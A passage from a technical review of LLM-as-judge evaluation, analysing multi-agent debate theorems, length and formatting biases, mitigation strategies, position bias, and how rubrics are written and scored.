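At λ = 1 this is the DeGroot model again. Suppose instead that λ = 0.8 and w = 0, and that the judges start at 0.90 and 0.10. Each judge's new score is then 80% the other's previous score and 20% its own starting score. Their verdicts flip in each of the first ten rounds and then stop changing. The scores settle at about 0.54 and 0.46, which returns each judge to its original verdict. Even a modest weight on the starting scores can therefore end an oscillation, though it may leave the disagreement unresolved.

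In both models, every new score is an average of earlier ones, so no score can leave the range of the starting scores. If all the judges start on the wrong side of 0.5, none of them can reach the right answer, however many rounds there are.

Pokharel and Dantu tested whether this limit holds for language models. Their agents ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms and gave a probability for each. The study covered ten cases, with five rounds of revision and 30 runs for each of three models. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above any agent's starting value.

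In 77% of Llama's runs, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range. This happened in 23% of runs for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b, both from 2025. With a margin of 0.02, the rate was about 75% for all three models, so the difference between models depends on the cutoff.

To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden anchor, b, which pulls on its opinion in every round and need not equal the opinion it first states:

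x′ = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b)

Here α is the strength of the neighbor's pull and β the strength of the anchor's. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the model to two runs of each case and predicted the changes in a third. For Llama, the hidden-anchor model explained 44% of the variation in those changes, compared with about 5% for the two averaging models. For Qwen it did no better on average than the averaging models, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. They acknowledge that their positive result comes from a single language model, and that they inferred the anchor from its outputs without finding it inside the model.

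The averaging models also performed poorly, explaining at most 13% of the variation for any of the three. They show how oscillation could happen, but these results give little reason to trust their predictions. An anchor can also pull towards a wrong answer. Llama moved the most, but its final consensus was correct in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

### Two theorems that appear to disagree

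More rounds of argument require more model calls, so to justify them, a panel that argues has to be more accurate than one that votes on its first verdicts. Voting alone can improve accuracy a lot. If five judges make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, claim to prove that debate is more accurate than this first vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that in their model, debate does not, on average, increase a judge's belief in the correct answer.

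Choi and colleagues represent a judge's belief as a set of counts, like colored balls in an urn. If 6 of its 10 balls stand for the correct answer, the judge gives that answer with probability 0.6. After reading the panel's answers, it adds one matching ball for each. If five judges start with the same urn and all see all five answers, including their own, three answers will be correct on average, which makes 9 balls out of 15, or 0.6 again. A round with five correct answers raises the belief to 0.73, and a round with only one lowers it to 0.47.

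A quantity that behaves like this is a martingale: its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. To see when this holds, suppose a judge has S balls and a belief p in the correct answer, and reads m answers from judges whose average belief is q. Its expected new belief is

(Sp + mq) / (S + m)

This equals p when q = p, which is the condition in the theorem. Otherwise the judge moves towards its neighbors, as in the DeGroot model, and gives its own view weight S / (S + m). Because S grows every round, later rounds move a judge less. Choi and colleagues also describe an extension to panels of agents that differ from one another, in which a collective measure of belief is the martingale.

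In the urn model, verdicts can also flip by chance. Each verdict is a random draw, so a judge whose belief has settled at 0.6 will still give different verdicts in two successive rounds 48% of the time. A vote over several rounds would average out this noise.

Discussion can change how often the vote is right even when it leaves the judges' expected belief unchanged. In the example with five judges, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 67.5% after one round, although each judge is still right 60% of the time on average. The vote becomes less accurate because the judges have all read the same lucky or unlucky set of answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

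Hu and colleagues instead model a judge that is unsure which interpretation of the task is correct and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after reading the other responses. They assume that the correct interpretation fits the task best and is the most likely to produce the right verdict, that no judge rules it out at the start, and that the judges' responses are independent given an interpretation. They also assume that at least one opening response fits the correct interpretation better than it fits any other interpretation, which excludes questions that the whole panel misreads.

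The first step of the proof doesn't establish that one good response makes the next round more accurate, because it effectively compares a set of responses with the same set minus the good one, rather than one round with the next. Suppose the good response is twice as likely under the correct interpretation as under a rival, while each of six others is only two-thirds as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the correct interpretation by 2 × (2/3)^6, or about 0.18, so the panel moves away from it.

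The assumption that the judges are independent is also hard to defend after the first round, because they have read one another's responses. If five judges repeat one argument, the formula counts it as five pieces of evidence. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases.

The proof has a second gap in its comparison of debate with voting. It assumes that the first majority vote is at most as accurate as the average judge, plus a "minor" error term. With five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, that term must be at least 8 percentage points, and with 101 judges it must be about 38. The proof drops its error terms on the grounds that they become negligible for large panels or well-calibrated judges, but in this example the first term grows with the panel. The derivation supports only the claim that debate is more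 accurate than the first vote minus the error terms, so debate could still be less accurate than the vote. In the same paper's experiments, voting beat debate for several combinations of model and dataset.

The bound holds without an error term when the judges always agree and so have nothing to debate. It also holds on two-option questions when the judges are independent and each is right less than half the time, because voting then makes the panel less accurate than its average member.

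The technical differences between the two models reflect different assumptions about what a judge can learn from an argument. In the urn model, every answer adds one ball, however good its reasoning. In the Bayesian model, judges can tell how well each response fits the correct interpretation, so good reasoning can persuade them more than bad reasoning does.

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues gave correct answers an advantage by making any agent that answered correctly keep its answer for the rest of the debate. This breaks the martingale, since only wrong answers can then change. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. The method requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used for real judging. Two practical versions, which favor the previous round's majority, did better than ordinary debate with that model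 but averaged slightly below a plain vote.

In most of their tests, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as a martingale would. But debate can lower accuracy more than the urn model suggests. On 100 arithmetic questions, the Qwen agents' first vote was right 99% of the time, but their vote after three rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses was right only 67%. A single agent averaged 81%.

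### What the D3 convergence theorem assumes

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) presents a convergence theorem for a different set-up, in which an advocate defends each answer and a judge scores both sides every round. If the expected gap between the two scores converges to a true difference Δ, the probability that the actual gap is within any chosen distance of Δ approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

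The theorem assumes that the expected gap approaches the true difference, which is what a skeptic about debate doubts. The proof adds only that the variance around the expected gap shrinks to zero.

That variance comes from a model that doesn't measure the size of the gap. It uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate an unknown proportion from successes and failures, and counts a round as a success if the gap grew. After r rounds with s successes, and starting with no preference among the possible values, the estimated gap is

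(1 + s) / (2 + r)

If the gap grows by 0.01 in each of 20 rounds, it reaches 0.20, but the formula gives 0.95. If the gap jumps to 0.90 in the first round and then shrinks by 0.001 in each of the next 19, it ends at 0.88, but the formula gives 0.09. If the gap rises and falls in alternate rounds, the estimate is near 0.5, and its uncertainty shrinks as the rounds continue.

Harrasse and colleagues also argue that having several parallel advocates for each answer widens the expected score gap when the judge keeps the best defense on each side. This isn't true in general. Suppose every defense of the better answer scores 9, while a defense of the worse one is equally likely to score 9 or 5. The average gap is 2 with one advocate per side. With three, the worse answer's best score averages 8.5, so the gap shrinks to 0.5.

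An estimated proportion becomes more precise with more observations. This precision is no reason to think that stable scores are correct, since a judge with a length bias can favor the longer answer just as consistently.

### Corrections and new errors

None of these theorems establishes that a panel of judges should argue for more rounds. Whether it should depends on how often discussion corrects a wrong verdict and how often it spoils a right one. Let a be the share of judges who are right, c the chance that a wrong judge switches to the right answer in a round, and e the chance that a right judge switches to the wrong one. After the round, the expected share is

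a′ = a + c(1 − a) − ea

Suppose a fraction a of the judges are right before a new round of argument. If the round switches a fraction c of the wrong judges to the right answer and a fraction e of the right judges to the wrong one, accuracy rises only if c(1 − a) is greater than ea. When 80% of the judges are already right, c has to be more than four times e, because right judges outnumber wrong ones four to one.

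If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would approach c / (c + e) from any starting point. With c = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the limit is 75%. Judges who start at 60% would reach 66% after one round and about 70% after two. That is higher than the 68% that five independent judges would get by voting immediately, even if discussion had made the judges unanimous and voting no longer helped. Five judges who start at 90% would be right 99% of the time if they voted immediately, but further discussion would lower their individual accuracy towards 75%.

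## Experiments that vary length and formatting

If every judge on a panel shares a preference, neither voting nor discussion can correct it. A preference for longer answers was one of the first that researchers measured. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

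The longer blog posts may simply have been better, so Saito and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer one and often disagreed with people who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured bias as the difference between two error rates:

bias = P(judge picks longer, given that the person picked shorter) − P(judge picks shorter, given that the person picked longer)

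GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43. This measure can be positive even if the judge favors longer answers no more than people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a judge ignores the content and picks the longer answer at random 60% of the time. The judge is wrong in 60% of the cases where people chose the shorter answer and 40% of the cases where they chose the longer one, so its score is 0.2. Some of GPT-4's 0.33 could therefore come from ordinary errors combined with a preference for length that people share.

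Another way to hold quality steady is to use pairs that people rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken chatbot answers, and every audio model tested as a judge preferred the longer answer. This had little effect on the ranking of the chatbots, with a correlation above 0.9, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favor particular chatbots.

### Added information and matched lengths

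Longer answers usually contain more information, which is a good reason to prefer them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the main reason longer answers win. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question.

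Their judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which also wrote the standard answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. When the researchers pasted each answer three times in a row, it won less than half of its comparisons with the standard answer. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Zheng and colleagues had earlier tried repeating the items in a list. Saito and colleagues report that this fooled GPT-4 less than 10% of the time, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time.

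Hu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for concise answers, detailed answers, and detailed answers that were also relevant and logical. The table gives the share of comparisons each kind won, according to people and the judge. The matched columns use AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each answer with a reference of similar length.

| Kind of answer | People, standard reference | GPT-4, standard reference | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
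| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did. So in this test, people shared most of the judge's preference for longer answers.

For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers, each covering a 200-word range, up to 1,000 words. Comparing each answer with a reference from the same range brought the judge's results within about a point of people's in all three rows. But the ranges are wide, so a 40-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word one.

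Matching answers by length also keeps a judge from assessing whether the length suits the task, which it should sometimes do. In one example, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred the much shorter standard one. When the long answer was compared with a reference of similar length, GPT-4 and people agreed, but neither could mark it down for being longer than the question needed.

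Length matching can also show how much of a training gain depends on longer answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the average answer of TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate from 7.3% to 15.7%. Against references matched for length, the win rate rose from 10.9% to 17.9%. The gains are 8.3 and 7.0 percentage points, but the matched test starts from a higher win rate. On the Bradley-Terry scale the gains are 0.85 and 0.57, so matching removes about a third of the improvement. For the 7B and 13B versions, it removes almost half.

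These experiments don't fully establish that information explains the advantage of longer answers. Asking for detail increases both length and information. The repeated and padded answers add length without information, but they are also obviously bad. The experiments don't test fluent elaboration that adds nothing, the kind of text Xu and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini always preferred.

### Expanding an answer and cutting one short

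Soumik tested this kind of elaboration on five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions covering mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following. It then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178, adding detail but no new facts. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1 and ties count as zero.

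A second set of 25 pairs tests whether judges notice missing content. A program cut long answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary. In these pairs the longer answer is better, and the score is how often the judge chose it.

| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, reasoning first | Length bias, combined | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt | Complete answer chosen, reasoning first | Complete answer chosen, combined |
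| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

"Combined" means an order swap, written reasoning and a rubric together.

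With the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favored the longer answer. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts. Sampling error could explain that difference unless Claude judged about 80% of the pairs to be ties.

The expansion pairs have two flaws. In 16 of the 50, the expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so a preference for the longer answer there is a preference for the original. The longer answer also came first in 34 pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36. Position probably doesn't explain most of the result, since swapping the order changed the length scores by at most 0.16.

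All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one. Soumik concludes that length alone can't explain the preferences on the expansion pairs, but this doesn't follow for the two Gemini models and Llama. A judge that looked only at length would also favor the expanded answers and choose every complete one. The result is more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which chose complete answers without showing a clear preference for length elsewhere.

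The truncation test also can't show what happens when the longer answer is wrong. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chiang and Lee tested this in 2024 on questions whose answers appear directly in the prompt. They found that GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one correct.

### Markdown against plain prose

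To isolate formatting, Soumik had the judges compare the same content as plain prose and in markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw all 50 pairs in both orders. A positive score means the judge favored markdown.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
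| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Each topic has only ten questions, but the contrast between mathematics and creative writing is large for the Gemini models and Claude. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, so Soumik checked 30 of the pairs with human readers.

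Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, chose the version they would rather read and use. They preferred markdown 63% and 50% of the time, or 57% overall. Another volunteer picked "Response 1" every time, so Soumik excluded those answers. The two remaining readers agreed on 53% of the pairs, for a kappa of only about 0.06.

On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama is further from the human readers than its 73% suggests, because it called about a quarter of the pairs ties and the readers called none. It chose plain prose only once in 30 pairs. With ties excluded, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time, about as often as Gemini Pro, and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same as the readers.

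The check is small, and one of the readers knew the hypothesis and could see which version had headings. But even the reader who liked markdown more chose it less often than every judge except GPT-4o. The pairs don't show how much better a plain answer would have to be to win, because when the content is the same, a judge with a slight but consistent preference for markdown will choose it almost every time. Soumik's claim that formatting is the dominant bias is therefore about how consistently judges choose, and formatting may matter much less when the answers differ in substance.

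### What the mitigations changed

Soumik implemented nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The main tables compare four of the others with the baseline: an order swap, a rubric with five scored criteria, reasoning before the verdict, and all three combined. This table shows agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
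| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5. It corrected 69 of Claude's verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong, compared with 47 and 17 for Flash. Claude had the most room to improve because its baseline was the weakest. The rubric alone added about 2 points for Claude, Llama and Flash, made no difference for Gemini Pro, and lowered GPT-4o's agreement by a point.

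With 20 comparisons against the baseline, chance alone would produce about one result with p below 0.05 on average. Soumik uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Soumik reports three gains that survive the correction in the abstract, but two in the discussion. The tables support both counts because they include two different tests. The combined-strategy gains for Claude and Flash survive in both tests. Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning survives in a regression but not in McNemar's test, which uses only the verdicts that a strategy changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Llama's 4.5-point gain from the combined strategy and Flash's 4.7-point gain from the order swap don't survive in either.

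Other claims in the text contradict the tables more directly. According to an opening list of findings, every judge preferred shorter answers on the expansion pairs, but three judges have positive scores in the table. For Gemini Pro with an order swap, the p-value is 0.012 in the appendix text but 0.735 in the table.

Soumik also says that the combined strategy produces fewer ties than an order swap alone because its verdicts are more consistent. Only Claude had fewer ties, going from 131 to 50. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama had more, and GPT-4o had the same number. Even for Claude, greater consistency is probably not the reason. Claude called 98 ties with the plain prompt and 14 when it reasoned first. The order swap had 33 more ties than the plain prompt, and the combined strategy had 36 more than reasoning first. Claude seems to have called fewer ties outright, while changing its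 verdict between orders about as often as before.

On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, the pattern is different.

| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
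| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Having the judge reason first raised Claude's accuracy by 13 points, while the combined strategy lowered Llama's by 13. Both results hold after the correction. Ties count against every strategy with an order swap here, but the rubric alone also lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points, so ties don't explain all of the 13-point drop. Reasoning first was the only strategy that never lowered a judge's score in either table.

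Higher agreement with people did not mean less bias. The combined strategy moved Claude's length score from −0.12 to +0.14 and its markdown score from +0.68 to +0.73. Having the judges reason first lowered the markdown scores of Claude and Gemini Pro to +0.49 and +0.60, but raised every judge's length score except Gemini Pro's, which did not change. Agreement and length bias can rise together if the people who supplied the MT-Bench votes also liked longer answers.

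The main tables leave out majority votes over three answers from one judge at different temperatures. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. Voting can average out random variation, but a judge that favors markdown will usually favor it in all three calls. The amount of random variation depends on the model. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1. In a separate test with an open-weight judge, the chance of choosing the first answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs, which leaves more random variation for a vote to remove.

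Telling the judge to ignore length is the simplest remedy, but it did not stop GPT-4 from favoring longer answers. Zheng and colleagues put that instruction in their template in 2023, and Saito and colleagues appear to have used the same prompt. Saito and colleagues didn't run the same pairs without the instruction to see whether it helped. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but none of the nine strategies does this.

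### Two conflicting measurements of position bias

Soumik also gave each judge 50 pairs of identical answers, found position scores of at most 0.04, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues found large position terms for several judges, including +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat.

The measurements are on different scales, but they can be converted. Between equally good answers, and with no ties, a position term κ gives a score of

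P(first) − P(second) = 2σ(κ) − 1

On the score's scale, a κ of 1.36 becomes +0.59 and a κ of −2.40 becomes −0.83. A score of 0.04 converts back to a κ of only 0.08, so the difference in scale doesn't explain the conflict.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies. Its κ of −0.31, which comes from a single pool of answers, converts to a score of −0.15. With 50 pairs and no ties, sampling error alone could move a score by nearly 0.3, so the results for this judge may not conflict. The other judges are different models, and some of the disagreement may come from real differences between them.

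Ties on identical answers are a more likely explanation. Soumik's judges could call a tie, while Xu and colleagues told theirs to reply with only the letter A or B. A judge that detects two identical answers will call a tie, whatever its position bias. Soumik doesn't report how many of these verdicts were ties, but judging by the scores, most probably were. An unbiased judge that had to choose at random on 50 pairs would score within 0.04 of zero only about a third of the time, and five such judges would all do so only about 0.4% of the time.

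Soumik's results on MT-Bench show position bias when the answers differ. Assuming the first call of the order swap gave the same verdicts as the baseline, asking again in the other order removed Gemini Pro's winner in 42 of 400 pairs. The original winner was the answer shown first in 34 of those 42 pairs. Gemini Flash lost its winner in 34 pairs, and the original winner was shown first in 28 of them. If these changes were random, about half of the original winners should have been shown first. GPT-4o lost the most winners, 69, even though its table entries for the order swap add up to only 391 pairs.

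The net effect on all 400 pairs is still small, about 0.07 for Gemini Pro, because position matters mainly when the answers are close. With a κ of 1.36, an answer that leads by 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale wins 99% of the time when shown first and 84% when shown second. When the two answers are equal, the one shown first wins 80% of the time.

The prompts also differed, since most of the commercial judges in the study by Xu and colleagues had to answer immediately, while Soumik's baseline asked for reasoning along with the verdict. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much the tie option matters by itself. Running the same judges on the same pairs of different but equally good answers, with and without a tie option, would settle that. Until then, the near-zero scores on identical answers are not a good reason to stop swapping the order of the answers.

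## Experiments on how rubrics are written and scored

Soumik's rubric of five scored criteria made little difference on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar. But this is only one way to write and score a rubric. The criteria could instead be specific to each question, the judge could answer yes or no rather than choose a level, and a program could compute the verdict from the scores.

### A rubric with five weighted criteria

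Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. Answer A is 60 words long and gives four steps: blot the stain, dab on wool detergent, rinse with cool water and dry the sweater flat. Answer B is 300 words long. It covers the same four steps and adds advice on cotton, silk and carpets, but it recommends rinsing with hot water, which can shrink wool. A judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and a program multiplies each score by the criterion's weight.

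| Criterion | Weight | Score, A | Score, B | Weighted, A | Weighted, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Suitable for wool | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Clarity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Organization | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | | | 38 | 37 |

A wins 38 to 37 on the computed total. The judge then picks B in a separate field for its overall verdict, because B is more thorough. If that verdict is the one that counts, the weights had no direct effect on the result.

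The computed result is fragile too. Moving one point of weight from accuracy to completeness makes B win 39 to 35.

B scores well on completeness because the rubric defines it as "covers the topic thoroughly", so advice about carpets earns credit and a writer can raise the score just by adding material. A better version lists what the answer needs: "Explains how to lift the stain, what to clean it with, how to rinse and how to dry. Start at 5 and subtract one point for each missing step. Give no credit for anything else." Both answers now score 5 on completeness, which raises A's total to 47 and leaves B's at 37. A longer answer can still score higher by including a step that a shorter one leaves out, but material beyond the four steps adds nothing to the score.

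Adding a criterion that penalizes excessive length may work less well, because judges can be bad at detecting it. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of answers in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It correctly classified 70% of the answers labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too verbose.

### Weights, penalties and mandatory criteria

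Rao and Callison-Burch compute a total that allows for penalties as well as credit:

score = (weights of the criteria met − penalties triggered) / sum of the positive weights

An answer earns a fraction of the weight for a graded criterion. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a penalty of 2. An answer that meets the first two criteria and triggers the penalty scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 6, or 0.5. The program raises any negative score to 0, so two bad answers can both score 0 even if one is much worse.

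Other strengths can outweigh a penalty, but they can't make up for failing a mandatory criterion. If the sweater rubric has a mandatory criterion against advice that damages wool, answer A wins regardless of the weights.

Judges don't always enforce such requirements. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming question whose rubric required a complete replacement function. The judge found that answer B failed this requirement but still chose B for its better explanation. In another case, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge found that neither answer named a real quarterback and chose the answer that, by its count, met four of the five rubric items.

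These are selected cases, so they don't show how often judges make such errors. They also don't test whether a program that enforced the requirements would do better. Such a program would have rejected B in the programming case, because the judge had marked the requirement correctly. In the quarterback case, both answers would have failed, and the rubric would have needed a rule for when that happens.

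*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure how closely a judge's overall verdicts follow its own criterion scores. An analyst predicts the verdicts with two regressions, one using a weighted sum of the scores and the other also including their squares and products, and keeps the one that explains more of the variation. In earlier results that the paper cites, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. A total computed from the DeepSeek model's scores would therefore be a poor predictor of its overall verdict.

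The variation that the regression doesn't explain may come from considerations outside the rubric or from random noise. A high percentage of explained variation doesn't show that the judge followed the rubric's weights, because the regression uses whichever weights fit best. The figure could be 100% even for a judge that consistently gave organization ten times its intended weight.

Human graders can follow a points scheme much more closely. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't have the weights behind teaching assistants' marks for four chemistry questions, so they estimated them from the marks. The fit explained at least 98.5% of the variation on three of the questions, and the estimated weights were close to whole numbers. The assistants had probably added up points, as a program does when it computes the verdict.

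Computing the verdict from criterion scores doesn't correct errors in those scores, which depend on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three AI research tools against the same 931 weighted criteria. OpenAI's tool scored 0.62 and Google's 0.69 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and 0.77 and 0.81 when Gemini 3 Flash was. An earlier study with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had put OpenAI's tool ahead, at 0.70 to 0.69. The scores and the order of two close competitors therefore varied even though the criteria and weights were fixed.

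### Criteria written for one question

The rewritten completeness criterion applies only to questions about removing stains. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that this kind of specificity helps. Judges told good answers from bad ones better with rubrics people had written for the particular question than with coarser rubrics or none.

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time, so developers often ask a model to do it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) prompts the model to outline a strong answer, list likely mistakes, and then write four to seven questions that a judge can check independently. The model doesn't see the candidate answers, so it can't tailor the criteria to either one.

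Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the rubric matters. Annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, using only the instruction. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
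| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human rubrics than with their own. This is the strongest evidence here that the wording of a rubric can matter, but the gain may be smaller on ordinary questions. The researchers selected many pairs because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. As with LLMBar's constructed pairs, this selection makes judging harder and gives good criteria more errors to correct.

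The generated rubrics often missed criteria the annotators considered important. Across five generation methods, they included 26% to 54% of the annotators' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the annotators' criteria. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, although a criterion can be valid even if the annotators left it out.

Generating more criteria didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per question to 85.3% with up to eight.

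The gap was widest on safety questions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 25% of the time with a rubric it had generated and 91% of the time with the human rubric, which specified when a model should refuse. Since 25% is far below chance, the generated criteria must often have favored the worse answer.

Part of the gap may come from disagreement about what makes a good answer. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% lost the comparison. Under the generated rubric, which covered the arithmetic, that answer won. A user who wanted a rough figure might agree with the generated rubric.

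*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none. Llama's loss on LLMBar fits that warning. In RubricBench, though, all seven judges did better with their own rubric than without one, although five of them gained only 2 to 4 points. The survey also reports that rubrics generated by one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from other models' rubrics. Changing the model that writes the rubrics can therefore change what a benchmark measures.

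*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested using a checklist only where a judge's repeated evaluations were inconsistent. This sometimes improved the results, and the best way to write the checklist varied with the judge and the task.

Automated rubrics can do better than human-written ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics from the researchers' own automated method won 70% of their comparisons with other rubrics for the same research questions, while human-written rubrics won 28% and ordinary model-generated ones won 40%. But a rubric that wins these comparisons doesn't necessarily help a judge pick the better answer.

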